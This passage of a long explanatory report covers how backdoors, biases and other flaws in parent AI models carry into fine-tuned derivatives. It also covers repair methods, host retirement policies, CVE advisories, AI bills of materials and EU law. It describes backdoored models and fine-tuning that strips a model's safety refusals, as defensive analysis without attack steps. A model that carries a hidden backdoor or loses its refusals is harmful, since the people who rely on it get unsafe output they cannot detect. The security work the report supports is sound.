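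Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions and tested it with prompts that invited unfair lending. The model gave reasons based on characteristics such as sex or religion in 66.7 per cent of its answers before fine-tuning and 95.8 per cent afterwards. A weight repair raised refusals of general harmful requests above their original level, but reduced the share of answers with biased reasons only to 91.7 per cent. Adding a correction to the model's internal activity reduced it to 83.3 per cent. Even perfectly restoring the parent's behaviour would have left the share at 66.7 per cent, because that part of the problem came from the parent.

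An owner can usually tell whether the child inherited a flaw by running the same test on the parent and the child. If only the child fails, a safety repair is a sensible choice. If both fail, the owner needs a reference model without the flaw, which could be the patched parent. One untested option is to use the patched parent's answers to train a prefix for the child, provided that the training prompts set off the flaw. Another untested option is for a publisher to adapt TRACE by replacing the harmful requests with prompts that contain the backdoor's trigger, and the refusals with correct answers.

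The prefix seems more likely than the weight repairs to work on inherited flaws, because its teacher can be any model that lacks the flaw. The bias experiment comes close to showing that it does. Vicuna 7B used gendered words about as often as Llama 2 7B did (31 and 29 per cent), so it may well have inherited the bias from its own Llama parent. The prefix removed that bias. But the prefix was made for Vicuna, and a bias that shows in ordinary answers is much easier to find and train against than a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

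### Whether a fix survives later fine-tuning

Suppose Heron's publisher releases a patched parent and a developer fine-tunes it. The new child's weights are $P + F + D$, where $P$ is the original parent's weights, $F$ is the fix, and $D$ is the change from fine-tuning. The developer's data will normally contain neither the trigger nor anything else that trains the model to keep $F$, so $D$ can weaken or cancel $F$ without making the child worse at its task.

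Lost refusals are the most common example. Late in training, a publisher teaches the model to refuse harmful requests it can already answer, so the refusals are in effect a patch on the earlier model. Seth and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the refusals in 15 of 16 derived models.

Later fine-tuning also tends to weaken small, targeted changes. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) studied knowledge editing, which alters a model's weights to change particular facts. Full fine-tuning afterwards lowered the performance of the edits by 38.1 per cent on average. Training an adapter instead lowered it by an average of 28.7 or 29.9 per cent, depending on the type of adapter. The results varied with the editing method and the number of edits, and in a few cases the edits worked as well as before or slightly better. Although changing a fact is different from fixing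 a security flaw, a publisher may do both through a small change that affects the answers to a few specific prompts.

A fix may last longer if the publisher builds it in more deeply. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) used a model that had learned safe behaviour during its main training to teach an ordinary model, SmolLM2-1.7B. All the models then received the same final safety training. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the taught model kept more of its safety than an ordinary SmolLM2 did. It was also more capable than its teacher. The experiment covered general safety and did not test whether a fix for one specific flaw can become as durable.

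For now, it is safer for the owner to check a repair after every round of fine-tuning and reapply it if needed. A provider that hosts the derived models can do this with little effort using a patch like TRACE's. On a public registry, a developer who fine-tunes a repaired model may not know that it ever had a flaw, and so has no reason to check the repair. Seth and colleagues list the stability of repairs under repeated fine-tuning as an open problem, along with whether their advice on choosing a repair applies to derived models made by other people.

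## Records of what services and publishers did

The experiments show which repairs can work, but not whether a repair would reach the people who run derived models. Three cases in which a real parent model changed or disappeared offer some evidence on that. OpenAI and Microsoft run fine-tuned models on their own machines, alongside the parents. The llama.cpp project controls a program that runs many converted models, but not the model files. The publisher of Stable Diffusion 1.5 could remove only its own copy. Each case can show only that a route worked or failed once, not how often it does. None involved repairing a security flaw in a model's weights, so they are evidence about how changes reach those people, not about whether a patch removes a flaw.

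### Hosts that know every child

A customer who fine-tunes a model at OpenAI or Microsoft uploads training examples and then queries the finished model through the company's service. The finished model's name includes its parent's name. An example identifier in OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* begins with `ft:gpt-4.1-nano-2025-04-14`, and the identifiers in Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* start with the parent's name and version. Both companies also let customers fine-tune their fine-tuned models again. Each job specifies its starting model, so the host can trace a model back to its original parent. If Heron ran only on a service like this, its publisher could find Clinic in its own records without a provenance test.

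The host also has most of what it would need to recreate the child. OpenAI's record of a fine-tuning job lists the parent, the training file's identifier, the number of passes through the data, other training settings and the random seed. Unless the customer has deleted the file, OpenAI could in principle run the same job on a patched parent.

OpenAI already tests fine-tuned models too. According to a June 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company checks each new fine-tuned model in 13 categories, such as threats, instructions for self-harm and advice on committing crimes. It blocks the model if too many answers in any category fail. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) adds that automated safety tests continue after release. These tests would miss a backdoor whose trigger was not in the test prompts, but once somebody reported the trigger, OpenAI could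 try it on every fine-tuned model.

### What happens to the child when the parent changes

Microsoft's rules keep a model's weights fixed once it is generally available. Microsoft may still patch the software that runs the model, but only in ways that don't affect the outputs. Customers can therefore test a model once and rely on it, but a fix to a parent's weights would have to come out as a new version, and existing fine-tuned models would stay on the old one.

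Whether a service passes a patch on to its customers' fine-tuned models depends more on policy than on technique. Microsoft fine-tunes with LoRA adapters, so it could fix all its customers' models at once by loading their old adapters on a patched parent. Some of those models would then probably do worse at their tasks, as the copied film-tagging adapters did, and the customers would not have agreed to the change.

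Customers who use a parent model without fine-tuning it can receive a new version automatically. When Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o from its regional Standard service on 31 March 2026, it moved customers' deployments to GPT-5.1. Customers can choose to move when there is a new default version, when the old version retires, or never, in which case the deployment stops working. Customers with reserved capacity must move their deployments themselves.

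The AI Wire's *Microsoft Foundry details six-phase process for migrating LLM models* (2026), a summary of Microsoft guidance, reports that fine-tuned deployments receive no automatic upgrade and that their owners have to retrain or distil instead.

In *GPT-4 API general availability*, published in July 2023, OpenAI announced that it would retire its original GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024. Programs that called the plain models by their usual names, such as `davinci`, would switch to new models automatically, but customers with fine-tuned versions would have to fine-tune replacements on the new parents. OpenAI acknowledged that this was challenging and promised support, including priority access when fine-tuning opened for newer models.

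In the same announcement, OpenAI retired several embedding models, which return feature vectors as the parent model in the Mudjacking experiments does. Vectors from the new model could not be used with stored vectors from the old ones, so customers had to reprocess all their content. OpenAI offered to pay for this, a rare example of a parent model's provider accepting part of the cost that a change imposed on people who had built on the model.

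### When fine-tuned models stop working

OpenAI says fine-tuned versions now follow the same shutdown schedule as their parent models. On 14 October 2026, it announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini would shut down on 14 January 2027. This gave users three months' notice, although OpenAI's stated minimum for generally available models is six months.

OpenAI's wording has confused some customers. The company calls a model "deprecated" once it has announced the model's retirement, even while the model still works. It has also told customers that they can use a fine-tuned model until the parent "is deprecated", which literally means until the announcement. In a forum thread, *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, one participant had to explain that the fine-tuned models would run until OpenAI switched the parent off. The same ambiguity in a security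 notice could leave customers unsure whether they had months to act or no time.

OpenAI has not always shut down fine-tuned models at the same time as their parent. In November 2023 it announced that it would retire a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which it did in September 2024, but said that existing fine-tuned models were not affected. OpenAI's *Deprecations* also lists 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for two older models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, and 23 October for their fine-tuned versions. A publisher that shuts down a flawed parent therefore cannot assume that the flaw is gone from its service, because models fine-tuned from that parent can keep running.

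Microsoft allows this overlap deliberately. In May 2025, it announced in *What's new in Azure AI Foundry Fine Tuning* (davevoutila, 2025) that customers could keep using fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini models for 12 months after the parent models retired. Microsoft gave them the extra time because not every customer could retrain and test a replacement before the deadline. Customers did not have to take any action or pay extra.

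Microsoft has since lengthened the period for some models. It now retires training first and deployment later. After the training retirement date, customers can no longer fine-tune the parent, and after the deployment retirement date, existing fine-tuned models return errors. In February 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) gave 31 March 2027 as the deployment retirement date for both models. By June, Microsoft had moved it to 1 October 2027.

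The table compares the two services, using Microsoft's dates as of June 2026.

| Parent | OpenAI: parent and children stop | Microsoft: parent retires | Microsoft: children stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 14 January 2027 | 1 October 2026 | 1 October 2027 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14 January 2027 | 1 October 2026 | 1 October 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 January 2027 | 14 October 2026 | 14 October 2027 |
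| GPT-4.1 mini | 14 January 2027 | 14 October 2026 | 14 October 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 23 October 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 14 October 2027 |

Models fine-tuned from the same parent version thus keep running on one service for 8 to 12 months after they have stopped on the other. If somebody found a flaw in GPT-4.1 in the spring of 2027, OpenAI would have no fine-tuned versions left to repair, but Microsoft's customers would still be using theirs. Even if each host had a complete record of its own fine-tuned models, the two would still have to tell each other about the flaw.

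### Replacements that customers could not fine-tune

OpenAI names a replacement for most retiring models, but customers may not be able to fine-tune it. As of August 2026, OpenAI's list of "replacement base models" included GPT-5.4 nano for fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-5.5 for fine-tuned GPT-4, and GPT-5.4 mini for fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo. But in June, OpenAI listed only GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano for supervised fine-tuning. A customer who switched to one of these replacements would have to use it without fine-tuning and try to reproduce the old behaviour through instructions.

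A more capable parent may make this easy, since a new model sometimes needs no training for a task that an old one needed hundreds of examples to learn. But a customer in the forum thread who had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to play fictional characters reported that instructions and retrieved documents were not enough to keep a character's personality consistent.

Some replacements were also due to be shut down soon. OpenAI shut down fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano on 23 October 2026. Three weeks earlier, it had announced that the suggested replacement, GPT-5.4 nano, would shut down on 1 April 2027. A customer who switched to the suggested model would have had to move twice in just over five months.

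Microsoft's June schedule had a similar problem. It listed GPT-4.1 mini as the replacement for GPT-4o mini. Customers could fine-tune GPT-4.1 mini, but the fine-tuned versions stop working only 13 days after those of GPT-4o mini. The replacement for GPT-4o was GPT-5.1, which Microsoft did not offer for fine-tuning. The only GPT-5 model it did offer for fine-tuning was in private preview, for a single training method. Of the 29 models on the schedule that would retire between 7 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, only 9 had a listed replacement, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Foundry Retires 29 Models by 31 January 2027*.

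OpenAI is also phasing out fine-tuning. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it stopped new jobs for those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. On 6 January 2027 it will stop new jobs for everyone else. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the two models from the June list that are still running, shut down eight days later, so a child trained from either on the last possible day would be available for only about a week.

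Microsoft is letting existing customers train new versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for longer, until at least April 2027. Davevoutila invited OpenAI's customers to bring their training data to Microsoft and fine-tune there. They would bring their data but not their fine-tuned weights, so they would be retraining on a second copy of the same parent model. This would keep a customer's product running but would not remove a flaw in the parent.

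### No documented route for a fix

Neither company's pages on fine-tuning and retirement describe a way to carry a fix from a parent model into an existing fine-tuned model, whether by moving the old adapter to a corrected parent, repeating the customer's training job, or adding a weight difference. A host may have unadvertised tools for this, but customers can't plan around them.

The closest option to propagating a patch is to fine-tune the derived model again. A customer can start a new fine-tuning job from their own fine-tuned model and supply examples that correct the fault. This repairs the derived model directly, with the limits already described, but for a backdoor the host would have to disclose the trigger. OpenAI will also end this option on 6 January 2027.

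Retirements don't show how OpenAI or Microsoft would handle an emergency. OpenAI gives ordinary reasons for its recent ones, such as declining use and making it easier for developers to choose a model. Both companies reserve the right to act faster. OpenAI says safety or compliance concerns may require a shorter timeline, in which case it will give as much notice as it reasonably can. Microsoft can order an emergency retirement if a model has security or compliance problems. It does not say whether this would also end the extra year it gives models fine-tuned from the retired one, which matters most for an inherited flaw.

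### Recall as an alternative to repair

Both hosts can switch off a child model. Withdrawing a flawed model avoids most of the difficulties of repair, because the host doesn't have to work out whether each child inherited the flaw, design a patch that suits all of them, or check that fine-tuning has not undone the patch. After a model is retired, Microsoft's service responds to every request for it with an error code that means the model is gone.

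The customer bears the whole loss, because the child's training is lost along with the parent's flaw. Children that never inherited the flaw stop working too. Losing a model that sorts a company's support tickets is inconvenient, but suddenly shutting down one that a hospital relies on could be more dangerous than a backdoor that almost nobody can trigger. A host with good records could do better by testing the children first and suspending only those that fail, or by blocking inputs that contain a known trigger while customers retrain. Neither company documents doing either.

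According to OpenAI's history, the company announced on 20 March 2023 that it was ending four Codex models, which wrote computer code, and shut them down on 23 March. These were not fine-tuned child models, and the history gives no security reason for the shutdown, so the case shows only that the technical obstacles to a fast recall are small.

Even when a model is hosted, a recall may have exceptions. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date. If OpenAI shut down a model because of a flaw, it would have to refuse or end those arrangements as well.

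### Converted Llama 3 files

The developers of llama.cpp, a program that runs language models stored as GGUF files on ordinary computers, had much less control. Within days of Meta's release of Llama 3 on 18 April 2024, volunteers had converted the model and its early fine-tunes to GGUF and uploaded the files under their own accounts. These files turned out to have a fault that the volunteers had not introduced.

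Llama 3's tokenizer first splits text into chunks such as words, numbers and punctuation, following a fixed rule, and then divides each chunk into tokens. Splitting rules differ between models, but the GGUF files did not record which rule a model needed, and llama.cpp applied a general one. As a result, Llama 3 sometimes received text split differently from its training text, which could make its answers worse even though the weights were sound.

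At the end of April the project merged a correction that added the missing splitting rules to llama.cpp and a new field to the GGUF format naming each model's rule. Old files lacked this field, so the corrected program could not identify the rule they needed, and somebody had to convert the model again from Meta's original files or those of the fine-tuned child.

Getting the correction to users took several steps by different people:

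- The llama.cpp developers changed the program and the conversion script.
- The volunteers who had published GGUF files converted their models again and uploaded the new files.
- Users updated llama.cpp and downloaded the new files, which for a model of this size meant several gigabytes.

Users could avoid the download by naming the right rule each time they started the program, if they knew about this option. The project added a warning for everyone else. When llama.cpp loaded an affected file without the new field, it printed in capital letters that output quality would be degraded and that the user should consider regenerating the model.

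This warning reached the right people without anybody tracing lineage. The program could recognise an affected file by its missing field, regardless of the file's name, its uploader, or whether its page named a parent. This also worked for unpublished files. The warning about distilbert-student, by contrast, appeared only on the parent's page.

Users who did not update llama.cpp saw no warning, and those running it inside another application might never have seen its messages. An abandoned GGUF file stayed wrong unless another volunteer replaced it. The project's record shows what the developers changed and how they warned people, but not what share of the old files were regenerated or how many users kept using them.

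A security fix for a tokenizer or chat template would have to reach derived models the same way. For a backdoor in the weights, the program would have no missing field to look for. It could compare a file's hash (a short code calculated from its contents) with those of known bad files, but changing even one weight changes the hash, so the check would miss every fine-tuned child and find only exact copies of the flawed parent.

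### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

The flaw in Stable Diffusion 1.5 was in its training data. Runway published this image generator on Hugging Face in October 2022. It was trained on part of LAION-5B, a dataset in which the Stanford Internet Observatory found child sexual abuse material. David Thiel's December 2023 report for the observatory recommended that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, including derived models as well as the parent, be withdrawn from distribution where feasible, unless someone had added safety measures to them.

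LAION, the non-profit organisation that compiled the LAION-5B dataset, took it offline in December 2023. The dataset consists of web links and captions, not images, so LAION could patch it by finding and deleting links to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION worked with child-protection organisations that keep lists of known material, and on 30 August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, without 2,236 suspected links. Someone with an older copy could compare it with the new version and remove the same entries.

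A model has no equivalent of those entries, because training had combined the influence of all the images in one set of weights, and nobody could subtract the contribution of a few thousand. Retraining on the cleaned data would have produced a separately trained parent, and the CLIP experiments suggest that little of the existing children's training would have carried over to it. Recall was therefore the only practical option, and no retrained replacement for version 1.5 seems to have appeared.

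The original model page disappeared from Runway's Hugging Face account at the end of August 2024, eight months after the report and within days of the cleaned dataset's release. The timing alone does not prove that either was the reason.

The removal generally had less effect on the derived models that posed more risk. Full fine-tunes and merged models kept working because they held their own copies of the weights. Adapters and programs that loaded the parent by its old name stopped working on machines without a saved copy. Many of their owners probably first learned of the withdrawal from an error message about a missing file. The message did not include the reason, so the natural response was to look for another copy.

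Another account on Hugging Face hosts a mirror of the model, which its page describes as a copy of the deprecated original with no connection to Runway. Hugging Face's own documentation for Diffusers, its library for running image generators, has used the mirror's name in examples. A developer could restore an adapter by changing one line of code. The mirror helped with ordinary maintenance, but it also undid much of the recall.

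The model's open licence allows people to copy and modify it, so Runway could remove its own page but not recover files others had downloaded. A registry can do somewhat more, since it can remove mirrors and declared children from its own site. It would still miss children that don't name their parent, as well as files on other sites and private computers. Nobody seems to have counted how many derivatives of version 1.5 their owners withdrew, how many received extra safety measures, or how many remain in use.

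## Advisories, inventories and legal duties

People whose adapters depended on Stable Diffusion 1.5 probably learned of its withdrawal from an error message. Ordinary software has an established process for telling users about flaws. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the supplier, who prepares a fix and then publishes an advisory, a notice that describes the flaw and tells users what to do. Security teams compare the products named in advisories with lists of what their organisation runs. This process depends on somebody knowing which products have the flaw, and often nobody knows which derived models have it.

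### What a CVE record contains

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives each publicly disclosed flaw an identifier, such as CVE-2017-9788, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), many of them software suppliers, assign the identifiers and write a record for each flaw. The program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, require a record to describe the flaw, link to at least one public source and name at least one product that is affected or might be. The record should also name the fixed versions.

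Much security work is organised around CVE identifiers. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a scanner that finds version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server. A simple lookup shows that CVE-2017-9788 affects this version and that the owner should update it. When US government rules require agencies to patch all "known" flaws, people usually take "known" to mean having a CVE identifier.

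A software supplier can often describe the affected versions in a few words, such as "versions 3.2.9 and earlier", because it numbers its own releases in order. A fine-tuned model has its own name, a different publisher and no place in the parent's numbering. If Heron's publisher listed "Heron 1.0 to 1.3" as affected, a scanner would find no match at a hospital that runs Clinic, a model fine-tuned from Heron.

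The publisher could add Clinic to the record by name, but would then have to give its status. Some backdoors survived fine-tuning in the experiments and others disappeared, so nobody can tell whether Clinic is affected without testing it. The rules allow a CNA to mark a product "unknown" and leave it that way permanently if nobody has investigated. A record could therefore list Heron as affected and several hundred children as unknown, which would at least warn the children's owners.

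It is also unclear how many identifiers a family of models should have. CNAs must use a single identifier for products that share the vulnerable code, and should use different ones if the products don't share it or if the CNA is unsure. The rule refers to code, not weights. The volunteer's 4-bit copy differs from Heron only by rounding, so one identifier seems right for both. But fine-tuning may have changed every weight in Clinic, and Clinic needs its own repair, which suggests a second identifier. If every fine-tuned model got its own, one backdoor could have hundreds of identifiers, and a search for Heron's would miss most of the family.

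Suppliers have a milder form of this problem with ordinary software. At a July 2026 forum, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat said that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to connect a flaw in a component to the products that contain it (CVE Program, 2026). This causes false alarms and a lot of manual checking.

The CVE Program launched a pilot on 1 April 2026 to deal with this, according to its newsletter, *CVE Announce* (2026). The pilot lets suppliers that are CNAs add information to records about flaws in components they use, because a flaw in a component may affect each product differently. If the hospital supplier were a CNA, it could use a scheme like this to add Clinic's status to Heron's record, but the volunteer almost certainly isn't a CNA.

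### Whether models should have CVE identifiers

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that AI models mostly should not get CVE identifiers. It proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaches security, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no.

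Hidden code in a pickle file is a fault of the file format and the software that loads it, and converting the file removes the danger. Adversarial prompts work on models in general, so an identifier for one model would add no new information. NVIDIA compares them to SQL injection, in which an attacker puts database commands into a website's input. The database works as designed, and the fault is in the website that passed the commands on.

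NVIDIA makes one exception, for deliberately poisoned training data that leaves a reproducible backdoor in particular weights. Even then, it often prefers other measures, such as checking where the data came from.

Others in the field make a similar distinction. In October 2025 the programme's AI working group told the CVE Board (2025) that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* (2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other model behaviour. OpenAI also generally doesn't reserve identifiers for flaws on its own servers, so customers with fine-tuned models there are unlikely to get a CVE record if the parent has a flaw. They would have to rely on direct notices like the ones OpenAI sends about model retirements.

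The opposite view has support at the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Lai and Spring, in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, argue that AI is software and that its engineers must adopt identifiers like CVE's. In a 2020 paper, Spring and colleagues had considered how an identifier might work for a real attack, a T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from two public models for detecting people. A published model has a defined version and can stay in use for years, like most software products. An identifier for one model and one attack also allows specific advice, such as switching to infrared cameras. Spring and colleagues found a possible precedent in CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in Apple's Face ID that Apple fixed by "improving Face ID machine learning models".

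But Spring and colleagues made no recommendation. All trained models were then vulnerable to an attacker who knew their defences, so assigning identifiers to these flaws would have given every machine-learning product an open CVE record. The standard scoring system would have rated most of the flaws critical, and researchers might have stopped sharing models to avoid the stigma. Even with an identifier, nobody would have known whom to notify, because no list exists of which vendors use which models or their derivatives.

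The strongest case for giving inherited flaws identifiers comes from NVIDIA's own second test. A planted backdoor is specific to one model and its descendants, whose owners can respond by testing their models and repairing or replacing them. Assigning the flaw to the surrounding software works badly here, because hundreds of applications may run children of the same parent and have nothing else in common. The case is less clear for adversarial prompts. NVIDIA is right that some work on unrelated models, but Tan and colleagues found others that worked mainly on one parent's children.

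The current rules allow CNAs to assign an identifier to a flawed model. CNAs must not base the decision on the type of technology alone, and artificial intelligence is one of the examples given. They should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists, and should do so when people other than the supplier need to act, as is the case with an inherited flaw. They may treat a product that somebody has modified to include a backdoor as vulnerable, but must not do the same for general-purpose malicious code. Heron, a legitimate model that an attacker poisoned, therefore seems to qualify, while a model that an attacker built and uploaded as bait might not.

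Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) argues that the CVE Program has traditionally excluded backdoored models and should expand to cover them. The claim about exclusion seems too strong, since the program's rule on backdoored products is not listed among the changes in the latest version of its rules and was probably already in force. But the rule is worded with "may", which leaves the decision to each CNA. The CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the supplier, decides first. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation has to decide whether the flaw qualifies.

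### Reporting flaws that are not security vulnerabilities

Many problems with models, such as bias, don't fit the CVE definition at all. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, propose a separate system for them. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. Models are expected to make some mistakes, so one spam message that gets past a filter is not worth a report, but an easy and repeatable way around the filter is. Their system has four main parts:

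- longer model cards that set out what the model is for and what it should not do;
- a way to add common uses that the developer did not foresee;
- an independent panel to settle disputes;
- automated checks that reproduce the reported behaviour.

A panel judges each report against the model card, which causes difficulties for derived models. A child may have a different purpose from its parent, so the same behaviour could be a flaw in one and intended in the other. Many children have automatically generated cards, which would give a panel little to judge against. A backdoor would be a flaw under almost any card. But these four parts are meant to establish that a flaw exists, and somebody would still have to find the other models that inherited it.

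Timing is also a difficulty. In ordinary coordinated disclosure, the supplier learns of the flaw before the public does and has time to prepare a fix. Spring and colleagues point out that machine-learning researchers usually publish attacks without warning anyone. Even a careful publisher could not privately warn the owners of derived models it doesn't know about. To reach them, it would have to announce the flaw publicly, including the trigger, which would also tell attackers how to use the backdoor.

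### Who accepts reports

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied how AI companies receive reports of flaws. They selected 264 companies with substantial AI products from lists kept by Gartner, a market-research firm, and searched company websites, bug bounty platforms and security contact files for disclosure policies. They found that 96 (36 per cent) had no reporting channel and only 48 (18 per cent) mentioned AI flaws.

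Where policies took a position, they usually accepted reports about prompt injection (71 per cent), adversarial examples (80 per cent) and model extraction, the theft of a model through its answers (90 per cent). They seldom accepted reports about jailbreaks (27 per cent) or hallucinations (17 per cent).

The researchers sorted the companies into 46 that explain which AI reports they want, 115 that don't mention AI reports, and 103 that reject them or have no reporting channel. Since 96 companies have no channel, apparently only about seven have one and reject AI reports. Someone who finds a backdoor in a company's model is therefore much more likely to find no channel, or no mention of AI reports, than an explicit refusal.

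Piao and colleagues studied policies, so their figures don't show how companies treated the reports they received. The Gartner lists also leave out the individuals who publish many of the derived models on registries. An inherited flaw requires a way to warn others as well as a policy for receiving reports. If the hospital supplier found the backdoor in Clinic, it would need a way to tell Heron's publisher, who would then need a way to reach the law firm and the volunteer.

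### Searching an inventory for a parent

A security team can act on an advisory faster if it already has a list of what it runs. A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a product. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes two widely used standards for these lists, SPDX from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from the security organisation OWASP. An AI bill of materials also covers datasets, weights and the training process. SPDX 3.0 has sections for these, but Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco (2026) report in *AIGen* that tools for filling them in automatically remain scarce, and they built one themselves.

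*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compares SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6 field by field. Both have fields for a model's name, version and licence. The comparison found a field for the parent model in SPDX but no clear equivalent in CycloneDX, and no field for quantization in either. The practical difference may be smaller, since CycloneDX has a general pedigree section that can list the ancestors of any component. Both standards can link a component to a CVE record, but *TAIBOM* (2025) points out that neither connects the flaw to the models that depend on the component.

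A file's hash is a more reliable search term than a model's name. A sample record in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) identifies a cancer-prediction model by its SHA-256 hash, a 64-character code. A search for Heron could work like this:

1. Heron's publisher calculates the hash of each flawed weight file and includes it in the advisory.
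2. Each organisation searches its inventories for that hash. A match means it has an exact copy of the file.
3. It then searches for models whose records give that hash as their parent's. These are the declared children.
4. It repeats the third step with each child's own hash, to find grandchildren and so on.

Suppose that one hospital runs three products:

| Product | What its record contains | Result of the search |
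|---|---|---|
| Contract tool with the law firm's adapter | Hashes of Heron and the adapter | Found in step 2 |
| Chatbot with the volunteer's 4-bit copy | Hash of the copy, with Heron's as its parent | Found in step 3 |
| Ward assistant with Clinic | Hash of Clinic, no parent given | Not found |

The hospital's record for Clinic is accurate as far as the hospital knows. But the supplier never named a parent, and fine-tuning changed the weights, so nothing in the record matches the advisory. The hospital's search finds nothing, just as it would if the hospital had no connection to Heron, and the hospital may wrongly conclude that it is safe.

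Missing declarations also add up over the generations. If every developer names the parent with probability $d$, independently of the others, the chance that the search reaches a model $n$ generations below the parent is

$$d^n.$$

Wei and colleagues found a parent for 29.4 per cent of models on Hugging Face. At that rate, if declarations were independent, about 9 per cent of grandchild models could be traced back to the original model, and less than 3 per cent of the generation after. Nguyen and colleagues found a lower rate among models that a security scanner had flagged, of which 22.2 per cent declared a parent. Declarations are probably not independent, since careful developers may choose well-documented parents, so the true figures could be higher. A bill of materials generated from the site's `base_model` tags would have the same gaps as the tags.

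### What a signature proves

A publisher can sign a file by calculating its hash and combining the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the check succeeds, the holder of the secret key signed the file and nobody has changed it since.

The check doesn't prove anything about how the model behaves. If poisoned data had entered Heron's training before the publisher signed the weights, the backdoored file would still pass. The check doesn't prove lineage either, because the hospital supplier could sign both Clinic and its incomplete record, and both signatures would be valid. Heron's signature isn't valid for Clinic, because fine-tuning changes the weights that the publisher signed.

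Signing is more useful for delivering a patch. An attacker could exploit a public advisory by offering a fake repair containing a new backdoor. A signature lets owners check that the repair came from Heron's publisher. *TAIBOM* proposes separate signatures for the training code, the code that runs the model, the weights and the configuration. An owner can then tell which part has changed. For example, if a volunteer's GGUF file contains an altered chat template, a signature on the template would reveal the change even when the weights are unchanged.

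Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with GitHub, also lists signatures or fingerprints among its safeguards for open models, along with policies for incident response and for taking models out of service. The organisation warns that responsibilities can be neglected when so many parties are involved.

### Finding children that nobody declared

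If a developer does not declare a model's origins, the remaining option is to run a provenance test on the model itself. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compares such techniques to fingerprinting in criminal investigations, since both are useful even though a determined person can get around them. The institute expects the main barrier to adoption to be integration with the platforms that distribute models, more than the techniques themselves.

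The exact weight comparison described earlier needs both models' weights, and a registry already has these for every model it hosts. It could run the comparison when a developer uploads a model and suggest a parent if the field is empty. Clinic's page would then name Heron, and the hospital's search could find it. Someone would need to confirm the suggestion, since sibling models also match.

For open weights already in circulation, the institute suggests stopping downloads to slow the spread of a harmful model and releasing a safer version to make the old one obsolete sooner.

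### Duties under European law

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) comes closest to requiring somebody to patch a derived model. It binds manufacturers of products with digital elements, and *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) notes that these products include AI systems. Under Article 13, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must report it to whoever maintains the component and deal with the flaw in its own product. If the hospital supplier sells a product containing Clinic in the EU and finds Heron's backdoor in it, the supplier must fix the product, even though the flaw came from somebody else.

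The Act as adopted applies this duty from 11 December 2027. The reporting rules in Article 14 started earlier, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. None of these rules requires the hospital supplier to find the other models derived from Heron.

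The Act covers free and open-source software only if someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity, so the volunteer's 4-bit copy would probably be exempt. A company that publishes open weights as part of its business can't count on that exemption. A file of weights might not count as a product by itself, because the Act defines software as computer code.

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that build AI systems on it, and to keep that documentation up to date. Models released with public weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The exemption covers many of the models that are easiest to copy and fine-tune, so the publishers with the most derived models may have to share the least information with those models' developers. Providers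 of models with systemic risk have further duties under Article 55, including evaluation, cybersecurity and reporting serious incidents.

A developer who modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one, though Williams and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office expects this to apply to very few developers. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold for the computing power used in the modification, at one third of that used to train the original model. An ordinary fine-tune or adapter would use far less. Even above the threshold, the developer's duties cover only the modification.

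Neither Act requires the publisher of a parent model to repair models that others made from it. Whoever sells the finished product has the duty to fix it, but may have neither the training data nor a patch from the parent's publisher.

### Whether to regulate the makers of derived models

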